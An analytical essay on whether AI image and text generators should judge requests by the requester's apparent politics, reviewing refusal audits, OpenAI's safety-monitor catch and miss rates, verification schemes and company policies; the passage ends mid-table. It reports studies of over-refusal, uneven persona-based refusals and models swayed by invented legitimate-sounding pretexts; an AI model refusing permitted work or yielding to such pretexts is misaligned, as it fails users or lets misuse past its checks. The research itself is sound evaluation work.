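A declaration is more informative if it is harder for a dishonest person to make than for an honest one. Spence (1973) showed this in *Job Market Signaling* with two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see their education. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, in money and effort together. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't get that much education if *y*\* is above 1, because they would be left with less than the 1 they would get without it. The more productive workers will get it as long as *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education makes nobody more productive in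 this example. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

For an image generator, a verified newsroom account could be a signal of this kind. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its registered name, address and official documents. A person proving their identity needs a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A real newsroom already has these papers and would verify once. An operator whose accounts keep getting banned would need another person's documents each time, so verification would be harder for the operator than for the newsroom, as Spence's argument requires. A well-funded operation could still set up a front company.

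OpenAI already uses checks like these to decide what some customers can do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk of a model with hacking skills depends partly on the user and the "trust signals" around them. People who prove that they defend computer systems get fewer refusals. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary model declined to write code exploiting a published flaw, while the version for vetted users wrote it. Even vetted users are not allowed to use the models to steal passwords or break into other people's systems.

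Two smaller precedents are closer to political images. According to an error message that a customer quoted on OpenAI's developer forum, only verified organisations could use the image model gpt-image-1 through the company's API. Newsrooms and fact-checkers can also apply for higher limits on OpenAI's *Content Provenance API*, which checks where images came from, but this doesn't allow them to make riskier images.

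These checks make a person easier to identify and give them an account they have reason to keep. They don't establish anyone's politics, but they are probably better evidence about direct misuse than an opinion is. They don't prevent reuse by third parties. If newsrooms that never misused a picture had made all 10,000 requests in the first example, strangers would still have misused 500 of the pictures, about half the original total of harmful uses. A newsroom also has few honest reasons to want a convincing fake picture of a massacre, apart from teaching readers how to spot one.

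A badge that anyone can buy is much weaker evidence. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission imposed the fine in December 2025, partly because it considered the blue checkmark misleading. According to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. Honest and dishonest people pay the same price, and an operator who wants attention may get more for the money.

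Costly signals also shut out honest people who can't produce them. The mourner might be a refugee whose passport has expired, and OpenAI's page rules out expired documents. In Spence's example, raising the requirement from 1.2 to 1.8 demands more of the productive workers but separates the groups no better. Similarly, if a company asked newsrooms for more paperwork than it needed to keep operators out, the excess would only burden honest newsrooms.

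### Whether reuse really ignores the requester

The calculation assumed that strangers are equally likely to misuse pictures from either side. This is open to doubt because the two sides may word their requests differently, and so get different pictures, and may post them to different audiences.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the American election from July to September 2024. They used GPT-4o to classify the images and judged about 12% to be AI-generated. A tenth of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of the sharing. They also identified 128 "superspreaders", accounts that had posted many AI images and received many reposts. Based on their profiles, 64 appeared to lean right, 24 appeared to lean left and 40 had no clear affiliation. About 83% paid for X's premium service,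 which includes the blue checkmark.

A picture that pleases the American right may therefore have more prolific accounts ready to share it. Conservatives were also more likely both to see and to share misinformation in Twitter discussions of the Covid pandemic, according to *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022).

Neither study measured *r*. Chen and colleagues counted AI images whether or not they did harm, and some superspreaders may have made the pictures they posted, which would count as direct use. But the results make equal reuse doubtful, and the calculation depends heavily on that assumption. If third parties harmfully reuse 8% of the pictures from the admirer's side and 2% of those from the mourner's, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 3.1, and refusing the admirer's side prevents 76% of the harm instead of 60%. If the rates are swapped,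 the ratio is 0.8 and the mourner's side is riskier.

The swapped version is at least as plausible for the soldiers, because once a fake image accusing an army is exposed, the army can use it to dismiss real photographs. A company would need to know which side's images were more likely to be reused in each conflict before it could use apparent side to predict reuse.

The reason for the difference also matters. If admirers' pictures spread further because they look more heroic, a check on the finished picture can detect that without considering anyone's politics. But if admirers post to larger or angrier audiences, two identical pictures would carry different risks, and the requester's side would be a clue to which is riskier. The clue would be rough, because a mourner with a large following can start more reposts than an admirer with a small one.

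## How models respond to who seems to be asking

A model may have learned in training to respond to a requester's apparent side, even if its developer never wrote a stance rule. A test for this has to change the requester's side but not the side of the requested content. In the soldiers example, replacing the mourner with the admirer changes only the requester, while putting the soldiers in the other army's uniforms changes the content. Many published tests change both at once, and most of them are about text.

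### Invented users and their football teams

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request that the model might refuse. GPT-3.5 also wrote the biographies, five for each group, so they reflect how it portrays, for example, a conservative or a Latino American. Some requests were political, such as a request to argue for nationalising all major industries. Others were for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. The researchers used GPT-4o to identify which replies were refusals.

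GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time when the user was a conservative and 76% of the time when the user was a liberal. For left-leaning requests, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some invented users and answered for others, so both the rates and the gaps are probably larger than they would be for ordinary requests.

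GPT-3.5 refused people on both sides more often when they wanted an argument they would probably disagree with, whereas a stance rule designed to prevent harm would treat one side as riskier. When users asked for restricted information, their politics made no significant difference on average, though it did affect some individual requests. The mourner and the admirer both want a picture that suits their views, so GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals would probably have helped both of them.

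GPT-3.5 also responded to details that only hinted at a user's politics. Li and colleagues compared each invented user's pattern of refusals with the patterns for declared conservatives and liberals. The patterns for older, white and male users were closer to the conservative one than those for younger, Black and female users. Among the five Latino biographies, the Cuban American's pattern was the most conservative, and Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Latinos. The model treated Dallas Cowboys fans much like declared conservatives. Across NFL teams, the fans' actual politics correlated with the model's treatment of them at 0.42.

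Politics doesn't explain all the differences. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than any other team's fans for every kind of request. It refused them 7% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones. Some of this could be due to the particular biographies, since two sets written for the same ethnic group sometimes led to different refusal rates on requests for restricted information.

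Few people give a chatbot five sentences about their background, but Li and colleagues note that ChatGPT can retain details from earlier conversations. A model may therefore have access to a user's favourite team even if the current request doesn't mention it.

### How much of the effect remains in later models

Li and colleagues tested one model. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 small and medium-sized models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. They used 15 personas (brief descriptions such as "a Muslim person" or "a transgender man") and three harmless tasks: rating how offensive a text was, rating how polite it was, and deciding whether one sentence followed from another.

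The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, one Llama 2 model refused 87% of the time, while a Llama 3.2 model refused 0.1% of the time. Newer models from Meta and Alibaba mostly refused less than their predecessors, but Google's refused more. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 13% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and almost none without one.

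Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that some of the persona effect remained after they accounted for model, task and wording. Their regression coefficients imply that the odds of a refusal were about 13 times as high for "a Black person" as for "a man", and about 8 times as high for "a White person". Without those adjustments, the models refused on average about 15% of the time for the Black persona and 4% for the man. In the first version of their paper, the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated persona effects, but they left that claim out of the published abstract.

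These results are only weak evidence about how models treat requesters. The prompts asked how a Black person, for example, would rate a text, so the model was speaking for the persona rather than answering a request from them. A model might sensibly decline to guess what Black people find offensive, and the high refusal rate for the White persona suggests that any mention of race made refusal more likely. None of the personas had a political side.

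### Expressing an opinion and organising other people

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) varied the side of the content instead. It drew on research that found Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could lead to collective action, and examined whether AI models refuse requests in the same pattern.

The researchers wrote requests on 18 topics, with 12 versions for each topic. Each version either expressed an opinion or sought help organising others, either supported or opposed the government, and was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Everything requested was lawful and nonviolent. The table shows how often four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused the requests in English.

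| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Refusals rose by 15 percentage points on average when a request opposed the government, and by 27 when it involved organising people. The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. For non-political activities, organising raised refusals by only 8 points.

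The setting mattered even more. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

Four American models had a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together refused 15% of requests to organise people and 0.5% of requests to express an opinion, and nearly all of these refusals concerned China. The models refused requests to organise about 14 percentage points more often when the requests opposed the government, but opposition made no difference for requests to express an opinion. Perhaps the models were responding to the danger that organisers face in China, though the study didn't test this.

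The evidence that Chinese models refuse political requests more in general is weaker. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

All the requests were in the first person, so someone who wanted help opposing a policy also appeared to oppose it. The 15-point effect could therefore be a response to the requester, the content or both. The requester's side is a poor explanation for the effect of organising, because it appeared among the government's supporters as well as its opponents.

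The models' refusals depend more on what people could do with a text than on whose side it takes, so they resemble a reuse rule more than a stance rule. Yet the models refused to help with lawful petitions. A reuse rule can be as unfair as a stance rule if the company that writes it counts the wrong things as harm.

### Paired-prompt tests by the companies

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The resulting even-handedness scores appear below, with later ones from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

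| Model | Even-handedness | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | November 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | November 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% | September 2026 |
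| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% | September 2026 |

Llama 4 also refused most often in the 2025 test, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Refusals alone probably can't explain Llama 4's low score, so many of its answers were probably lopsided. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Its even-handedness improved mainly on funny stories that argued a political position and on requests to persuade the user of something.

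Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade its own models, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion. But when Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, the two graders agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude seemed to put more weight than GPT-5 on whether both sides got equally deep and well-presented arguments. A bigger problem for the 2025 ranking is that Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

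These tests don't isolate the effect of the requester's side because the paired prompts typically differ in content. One prompt might ask the model to discuss Democratic healthcare policy and the other Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic also included some differences in how people with opposing politics might ask for help, but didn't score them separately. The refusal rates combine both sides, so they don't show whether models refused one side more often.

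OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to changing the requester. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In one version of a question about the border, the user calls its militarisation racist, while in another the user says the country is being invaded. Each user's politics are easy to guess, but the users also ask for different things.

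GPT-5 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced the most biased answers. The models rarely refused. More often, they stated a political opinion as their own, covered only one side or amplified the user's anger. The user's apparent side therefore seems to have affected what the models wrote more than whether they answered.

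OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few of the questions people ask ChatGPT have a political slant.

A model could do well on even-handedness by helping both sides with things it should refuse. Anthropic tests for this separately, with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

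### Image generators

No published audit of an image generator appears to vary the requester's political side while keeping the requested picture the same. A few audits vary what the picture shows.

*Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025) is the study closest to the example of the soldiers, because it swapped the attacking army. In March 2024, the researchers asked two image generators for professional photos of 41 Ukrainian cities, with either Russia or NATO attacking, occupying or liberating them. NATO has done none of these things in Ukraine. Midjourney, an American generator, made every picture. Kandinsky, developed by a majority state-owned Russian bank, blocked 49% of the requests. It blocked every request for a Russian attack but made some pictures of NATO attacks.

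Kandinsky did not consistently follow the Russian government's position. It also blocked some pictures of Russia "liberating" cities, which is how the government describes the war. Both generators have probably changed a great deal since then, so the results are better evidence that a generator can protect one army than that any current generator does.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 8,960 prompts to each of three generators. The prompts set 280 ordinary scenes, some about politics or policing, in different countries. The researchers counted a prompt as blocked only if the generator kept refusing it after up to five retries. DALL-E 3 blocked 152 prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105 and Google's Imagen 4 blocked none. Both DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 disproportionately blocked political scenes set in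 non-Western or authoritarian countries.

The researchers wrote each prompt in a language of the country it described. A prompt in Russian about Russia also suggests that the requester is Russian, so these results don't separate the effect of the requester from the effect of the content either.

All three generators rewrite a prompt before making the picture, and users of the ordinary apps can't see the new version. The main finding was that, when the generators granted a request, this rewriting added more stereotyped details to scenes outside the United States. An audit that counts only refusals would miss this unequal treatment. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with text. The Chinese models evaded the request in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

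Refusals also depend heavily on the generator. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests overall, 44% of those about race and 30% of those about religion. It refused one neutral request, about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people, on all three attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests.

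Testing directly whether the requester's apparent side matters would be fairly simple. Researchers could send a generator the mourner's and the admirer's messages with an identical description of the soldiers, then repeat both with the other army's uniforms. They would need many runs and would have to compare the finished pictures as well as count refusals, because the generator might give the admirer a less realistic picture instead of refusing.

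### Unfair treatment or reasonable use of context

A difference found by such a test would not necessarily be a fault. Li and colleagues point out that a model can fail people by refusing too much and harm them by refusing too little. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information least often when the invented users were in the oldest group. The youngest were between 13 and 17, and many parents would want a chatbot to be more careful with them. Refusing Asian Americans or Chargers fans more often is much harder to defend, since neither ethnicity nor favorite team has any plausible connection to what someone will do with the answer.

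GPT-3.5's uneven refusals probably did not prevent harm, although refusing one side more often could in principle do so when a requester's political side is weak evidence of direct misuse. The pattern made the model less helpful to people who wanted the other side's arguments, such as a student preparing for a debate, and more helpful to people who wanted propaganda for their own side. Li and colleagues also warn that someone could exploit uneven refusals by posing as a user the model refuses less often.

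A user's stated purpose is more relevant than the football team they support, but just as easy to invent. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to explanations that made a harmful request seem legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to write in the voice of an extremist if the user described the task as an academic or historical exercise. But some of those users would be real historians, and a model that ignored every explanation would refuse them too.

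Equal treatment is easier to defend for the essays and stories in Anthropic's test than for pictures of a war, because essays in favour of either party's healthcare policy are about equally harmless.

A company might avoid much of this problem by giving everyone a limited answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. The user's actual motive barely affected how participants felt about a reply. General information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The researchers concluded that developers should work on better refusals instead of trying to detect intent.

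Their study suggests that a limited answer loses less of users' goodwill than a refusal, which makes it more practical to treat the mourner and the admirer alike. The nine models the researchers examined rarely gave such answers. The study measured how users felt, not how much harm the answers did, so it doesn't show that intent is irrelevant to safety.

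## What the written rules and the image checks look at

Developers publish rules about which pictures they won't make, and OpenAI also describes the checks that enforce its rules. Most of these rules depend on the picture and the wording of the request, though some leave room for guessing about the requester. None of them judges a request only by the requester's apparent side or only by how the image could be reused.

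### Where a check can stop a picture

If the mourner sends her request to ChatGPT, one model screens it before generation, and a second, the safety monitor, checks the inputs and outputs. The monitor checks her text together with any picture she has uploaded, because a harmless photograph of a conscript and a harmless-sounding instruction can combine to produce a malicious edit.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes the monitor as trained to reason about content policies. By September, OpenAI described the same check for Images 2.5 as trained to reason about "prompt intent and content policies". The company doesn't explain what it means by intent, which could be what the requester plans to do or only the picture the prompt is meant to produce. Someone who asks for soldiers standing over people "asleep in red paint" wants a picture of corpses, whatever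 their politics. A monitor that assesses plans might treat the mourner and the admirer differently, but one that only detects euphemisms would have no basis for doing so.

For Images 2.0, OpenAI also wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, had a grading model judge each result ten times, and counted how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it draws. The table is calculated from the published totals.

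| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the check on the picture | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the check on the prompt | 60 | 49 |
| Missed | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode produced forbidden pictures much less often because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, much as it trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers in text. But the checks missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures it did produce, so both modes ended up safe in just over 99% of attempts.

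In both modes, the picture check caught more cases that the prompt check missed than vice versa. This is only limited support for judging the picture instead of the person, because it follows partly from the scoring. The grader counted a case as bad only if the picture broke the policy. A request for a bland picture with a vicious purpose would not be among the 685 cases, so the prompt check would get no credit for stopping it. The safer conclusion is that many prompts that lead to forbidden pictures don't look forbidden themselves.

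### One, two and three failures

OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 sorted the adversarial prompts by policy category. The model comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI compared both with Images 2.0. These are the results for the political category:

| Model | Safe picture | Request or picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
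| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |

No category had a significant difference in unsafe pictures shown. The measured rate was two-thirds lower for Sunburst than for Images 2.0, but the percentages fit a set of 282 prompts, on which Images 2.0 would have shown three unsafe pictures, Sunburst one and the third model two. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models had different results. If two models were equally good, three such prompts would all favour the same model a quarter of the time. Images 2.0 failed only three times, so even a new model with no failures could not have met OpenAI's threshold of a probability below 5%.

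The numbers are still good evidence that all three models rarely show a picture that OpenAI considers politically unsafe. It is less clear what the safe pictures showed. The prompts were meant to produce violations, yet about nine in ten ended in a picture that passed. Either the system toned the requests down or the generator drew something milder than the testers wanted. OpenAI published no examples with the figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a realistic photograph of a protest that never happened would count as safe.

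The trend is clearer in the hate category, where the newer models apparently blocked less without showing unsafe pictures more often. All three models showed unsafe pictures at the same rate, 0.36%, but the share of prompts that ended in a safe picture rose from 82.7% for Images 2.0 to 87.7% for Sunburst and 89.5% for Flare. Those increases were significant, though OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons it made.

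This scoring doesn't cover what happens to an image after it is generated. The fantasy videos of a ruined Tel Aviv would have received the same score whether they stayed on their maker's page or appeared as news in the Tehran Times. The test also doesn't measure over-refusal, because it used only prompts designed to break the rules, and a system that blocked every political cartoon would have scored perfectly. OpenAI adds that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply only to this fixed set of prompts.

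The choice of category matters too. The picture of the soldiers could count as political, as violence or as hate. Flare showed an unsafe picture for 1.93% of prompts about violence and gore, nearly three times its rate for political prompts.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so the figures above describe the previous model.

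### From matching categories to judging outcomes

In the April card, OpenAI wrote that it had moved from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to one based more on outcomes, meaning whether a picture is likely to do harm. Taxonomy matching checks the picture against a list of forbidden kinds of content, such as corpses, weapons or swastikas. A drawing of a lynching for a history book and a poster celebrating one could match the same entry on the list but have very different outcomes. In September, OpenAI added that it had evaluated how harms appear when people use the product.

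This probably resembles a reuse rule only to a limited extent. OpenAI presents the shift as a change in how it evaluates its safeguards, which need not change what it permits. The outcome it describes is also a harmful output, meaning a picture that reaches the requester, so it doesn't cover what happens after someone captions and shares the picture.

A company could extend the same idea to how images are used later. It could collect fakes that fact-checkers had exposed, use provenance data to find those its own generator made, and look up the original requests. If most of the requests came from people who wrote like the mourner, the company would learn more from that finding than from adversarial prompts. OpenAI's study of harms in actual use may include such work, but the company gives no details.

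### The case against blanket refusals

The present rules date from 25 March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model. The company had tried to stop its older DALL·E generators from producing any image of a public figure. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would allow images of adult public figures, subject to its other rules, and let those figures opt out. It expected the change to help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

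Joanne Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the new approach in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* and argued against refusing whole areas of sensitive content. She wrote that OpenAI's staff should not decide what people may create, because after every launch they discover good uses they had not imagined. She also objected to the usual practice of weighing an ordinary joke against the worst thing anyone could do with the same picture, because the joke always loses, even though small pleasures add up across many people. She added that companies overlook the harm of refusing because nobody sees the work that people would otherwise have made.

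Jang wanted staff to separate their own discomfort from the potential for real harm. The earlier model had refused requests to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian. The refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive.

Her argument also works against a stance rule, though she doesn't mention one. An employee who would refuse the admirer because he is repellent is reacting to his opinion. The admirer's message may be evidence of how he will use the picture, but the employee would need to argue that separately.

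The argument about worst cases also applies to reuse rules. Somebody could misuse almost any political picture, so a company that counted every misuse it could imagine, instead of those it had good reason to expect, would soon be back to blanket refusals. However, Jang writes about trusting users, not about strangers who reuse their pictures, and a trustworthy user can still make something that other people will turn into a fake news report.

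The change probably had commercial and political motives too. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* notes that xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images at the time, and that AI companies were under political pressure to be "less woke". Jang's arguments don't depend on the company's motives. She expected some people to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its standards, and thought this unfair to the research behind the decision.

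OpenAI's launch results include over-refusal, unlike those for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Outside testers had tried to get violent, abusive or hateful pictures, and OpenAI turned 1,266 of their attempts into an automatic test. The test scored the system from 0 to 1 on avoiding forbidden pictures and on avoiding over-refusal, with and without refusals by the chat model that reads the conversation first.

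| Test | Checks in use | Avoiding forbidden pictures | Avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | Prompt and picture checks | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.952 | 0.795 |
| Realistic requests of all kinds | Prompt and picture checks | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Realistic requests of all kinds | The same, plus chat model refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

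On the difficult requests, the chat model's refusals prevented some forbidden pictures but turned away many more acceptable requests. The refusals barely changed either score on the realistic requests. The chat model is the part of the system most likely to react to how a person writes, so these results are a reason to be careful about asking it to infer more. But the results are from early 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both the models and the checks.

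### Who has to avoid praising extremism

In the same addendum, OpenAI lets users make pictures of hateful symbols if the setting is neutral, which includes criticism and education, and if "they don't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas". "They" could refer to the users or to the symbols, so it isn't clear whether the rule bars praise in the request or in the picture.

Sometimes this makes no difference, because a system can judge the setting from the picture alone. A swastika flag in a museum case is in a neutral setting, and the same flag above an adoring crowd in golden light is not. But suppose two people each want a plain swastika flag on a white background, one for a school worksheet about 1933 and the other for a rally on Saturday. The pictures would be the same, so the system could separate the requests only by what the requesters wrote about their plans, and anyone who knew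 the rule could claim to be making a worksheet. Jang's explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity. She defends educational and cultural contexts and promises better methods to "identify and refuse harmful misuse", which suggests that the intended use matters as well as the picture.

The rule is narrower than a stance rule because it applies to clear praise, not to opinions a system has inferred from someone's account, so a committed extremist could still get the flag in the museum case.

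The rule would affect the pictures of soldiers only if the uniforms carried a hateful symbol, such as the emblem of an extremist militia. The mourner's request would then be critical and the admirer's would be praise. If OpenAI applied the rule to the wording of requests, it would grant the mourner's and refuse the admirer's, as a stance rule would, even though the pictures would be nearly identical. It would have to treat both requests the same way if it applied the rule to the pictures.

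Two other OpenAI policies probably matter more here, and neither mentions the requester's side. The company tries to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent pictures "in certain contexts", which it doesn't list. It also counts convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events as violations. The picture comes close to that description because it shows a real army's uniforms, but the soldiers aren't specific people and the street isn't named. OpenAI could reasonably refuse both requests or grant both with less blood. In 2025, it acknowledged that harmful gore was hard to distinguish from violence shown for documentary purposes, and chose to be more permissive than it had been with DALL·E.

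OpenAI also conceded that only the target would recognize some harassment. A picture of an empty bench might mean nothing to the monitor but be a threat to the person who was attacked there. The company relies on people to report such cases, which can't be caught by judging either the picture or the requester's politics.

### Rules at other companies

Other developers write rules about political images mostly in terms of purpose. These policies change often, so the dates matter.

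Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes when the aim is to deceive. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Under this policy, whether a picture of the soldiers is acceptable depends on whether it is used honestly. The mourner wants the world to see what the army did, but an invented photograph can't show that. She might mislead people without thinking of it as deception. The admirer might post his picture openly as a tribute.

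A written policy also doesn't determine what a generator draws. *A Safety Report* describes tests in which Google's Nano Banana Pro often changed unsafe prompts to produce safer pictures, which the researchers called "implicit sanitization". Seedream 4.5, a rival generator, tended to block requests or, when its filters failed, produce highly toxic images. On one benchmark, Google's model gave safe results 52% of the time and Seedream 40%. Changing the prompt could give the mourner and the admirer the same softened scene without anyone judging their motives, though they might not realise that the system had altered their requests.

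Since 2024, Midjourney has banned using its generator for political campaigns or to try to influence elections. The ban covers every party, so nobody has to infer the requester's side. But it depends on the image's purpose, which the requester can leave out of the request, and it wouldn't cover the soldiers unless one of the pictures was meant for a campaign. Avital and Vromen could have made a still version of their Gaza resort video without breaking the ban.

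xAI's acceptable use policy of 2025 was much more general. Users had to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect the system's safeguards. Such a policy leaves nearly everything to how the company applies it. It doesn't settle whether a fake massacre is harmful because of what it shows, who asked for it or where it ends up.

Anthropic used to prohibit campaign and lobbying material in general. In August 2025, it announced that it would narrow the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Like Google's policy, the narrower rule favours neither side and depends on judging what someone is trying to do.

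Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is more useful for judging a single request, because it describes an exercise Claude can use when the purpose is uncertain, which is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. A mourner and an admirer who want the same picture can get different answers only if "the same message" includes their words of grief or praise. A developer who wanted to judge images by how they could be reused could leave those words out and tell the model to imagine everyone who would want the picture, and then everyone who might come across it.

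### Speakers, audiences and the Rabat Plan

Lawyers who deal with incitement have worked on similar questions for much longer. The Rabat Plan of Action came out of expert meetings that the UN human rights office organised, ending in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012. It sets a high threshold for treating speech as criminal incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, with six factors for a court to consider:

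- The context, meaning the social and political conditions when the person spoke.
- The speaker's position or status, especially their standing with the audience.
- The speaker's intent, for which carelessness is not enough.
- The content and form of the speech, including how provocative and direct it was.
- The extent of the speech, such as its reach and the size of its audience.
- The likelihood of harm, including how soon it would follow.

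The Plan considers both speaker and intent, but "speaker" refers to a person's influence over an audience, not their apparent side, so including it does not support a stance rule. A general and a private might hold the same opinion of an enemy population, but the general is more dangerous because soldiers will act on his words. By that standard, a mourner with a million angry followers could matter more than an unknown admirer.

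Intent is closer to what someone applying a stance rule tries to infer. But the Plan requires intent to incite an audience against a group, and distributing material is not enough. The admirer's message is evidence that he approves of killing civilians, but not yet that he wants to persuade others to do it.

A court can also look back at what someone said, where they said it and who was listening. In the case of the soldiers, a generator would know what the picture shows and something about the war. Its only evidence of intent would be the request, and it would usually know nothing about the speaker's standing or the extent of the speech, because nobody has published anything yet. It would have to guess the likelihood of harm without most of the facts a court would use.

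The Rabat threshold is high because a conviction can put someone in prison. Refusing a picture does the requester much less harm, so a company can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court. But it can't cite the Plan as authority for a judgement based on two of the six factors.

### Meta's demand for clear intent

Meta's rules on hateful conduct let people share slurs or someone else's hateful material to condemn or report on it. Users must make that purpose clear, and Meta may remove the post if they don't. This is the closest a large platform comes to basing a decision on a person's declared side.

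It works better for Meta than it would for an image generator because Meta judges a finished post. The audience can read the condemnation in the caption, so the words that persuade the moderator also change how people understand the picture. If the mourner posted the picture of the soldiers with a sentence of grief and the admirer posted it with a sentence of praise, Meta would be judging two different messages. If a stranger reposted it with a new caption, Meta could judge that post separately. Lying would also work against the admirer's purpose, because he would be spreading the condemnation he wrote under his picture.

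In a private request to a generator, the declaration has none of these effects, because the audience never reads it and the admirer can write it without changing what he later publishes. To copy the useful part of Meta's rule, a generator would have to ask for the condemnation to be visible in the picture. The mourner could have her soldiers on a poster with "Remember the dead" across the middle, where a crop would not easily remove it. The admirer could order the same poster, but it would not honour the army.

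The table shows the evidence that each rule depends on.

| Rule | What the picture shows | What the person writes | Who the person is | Reach or effect |
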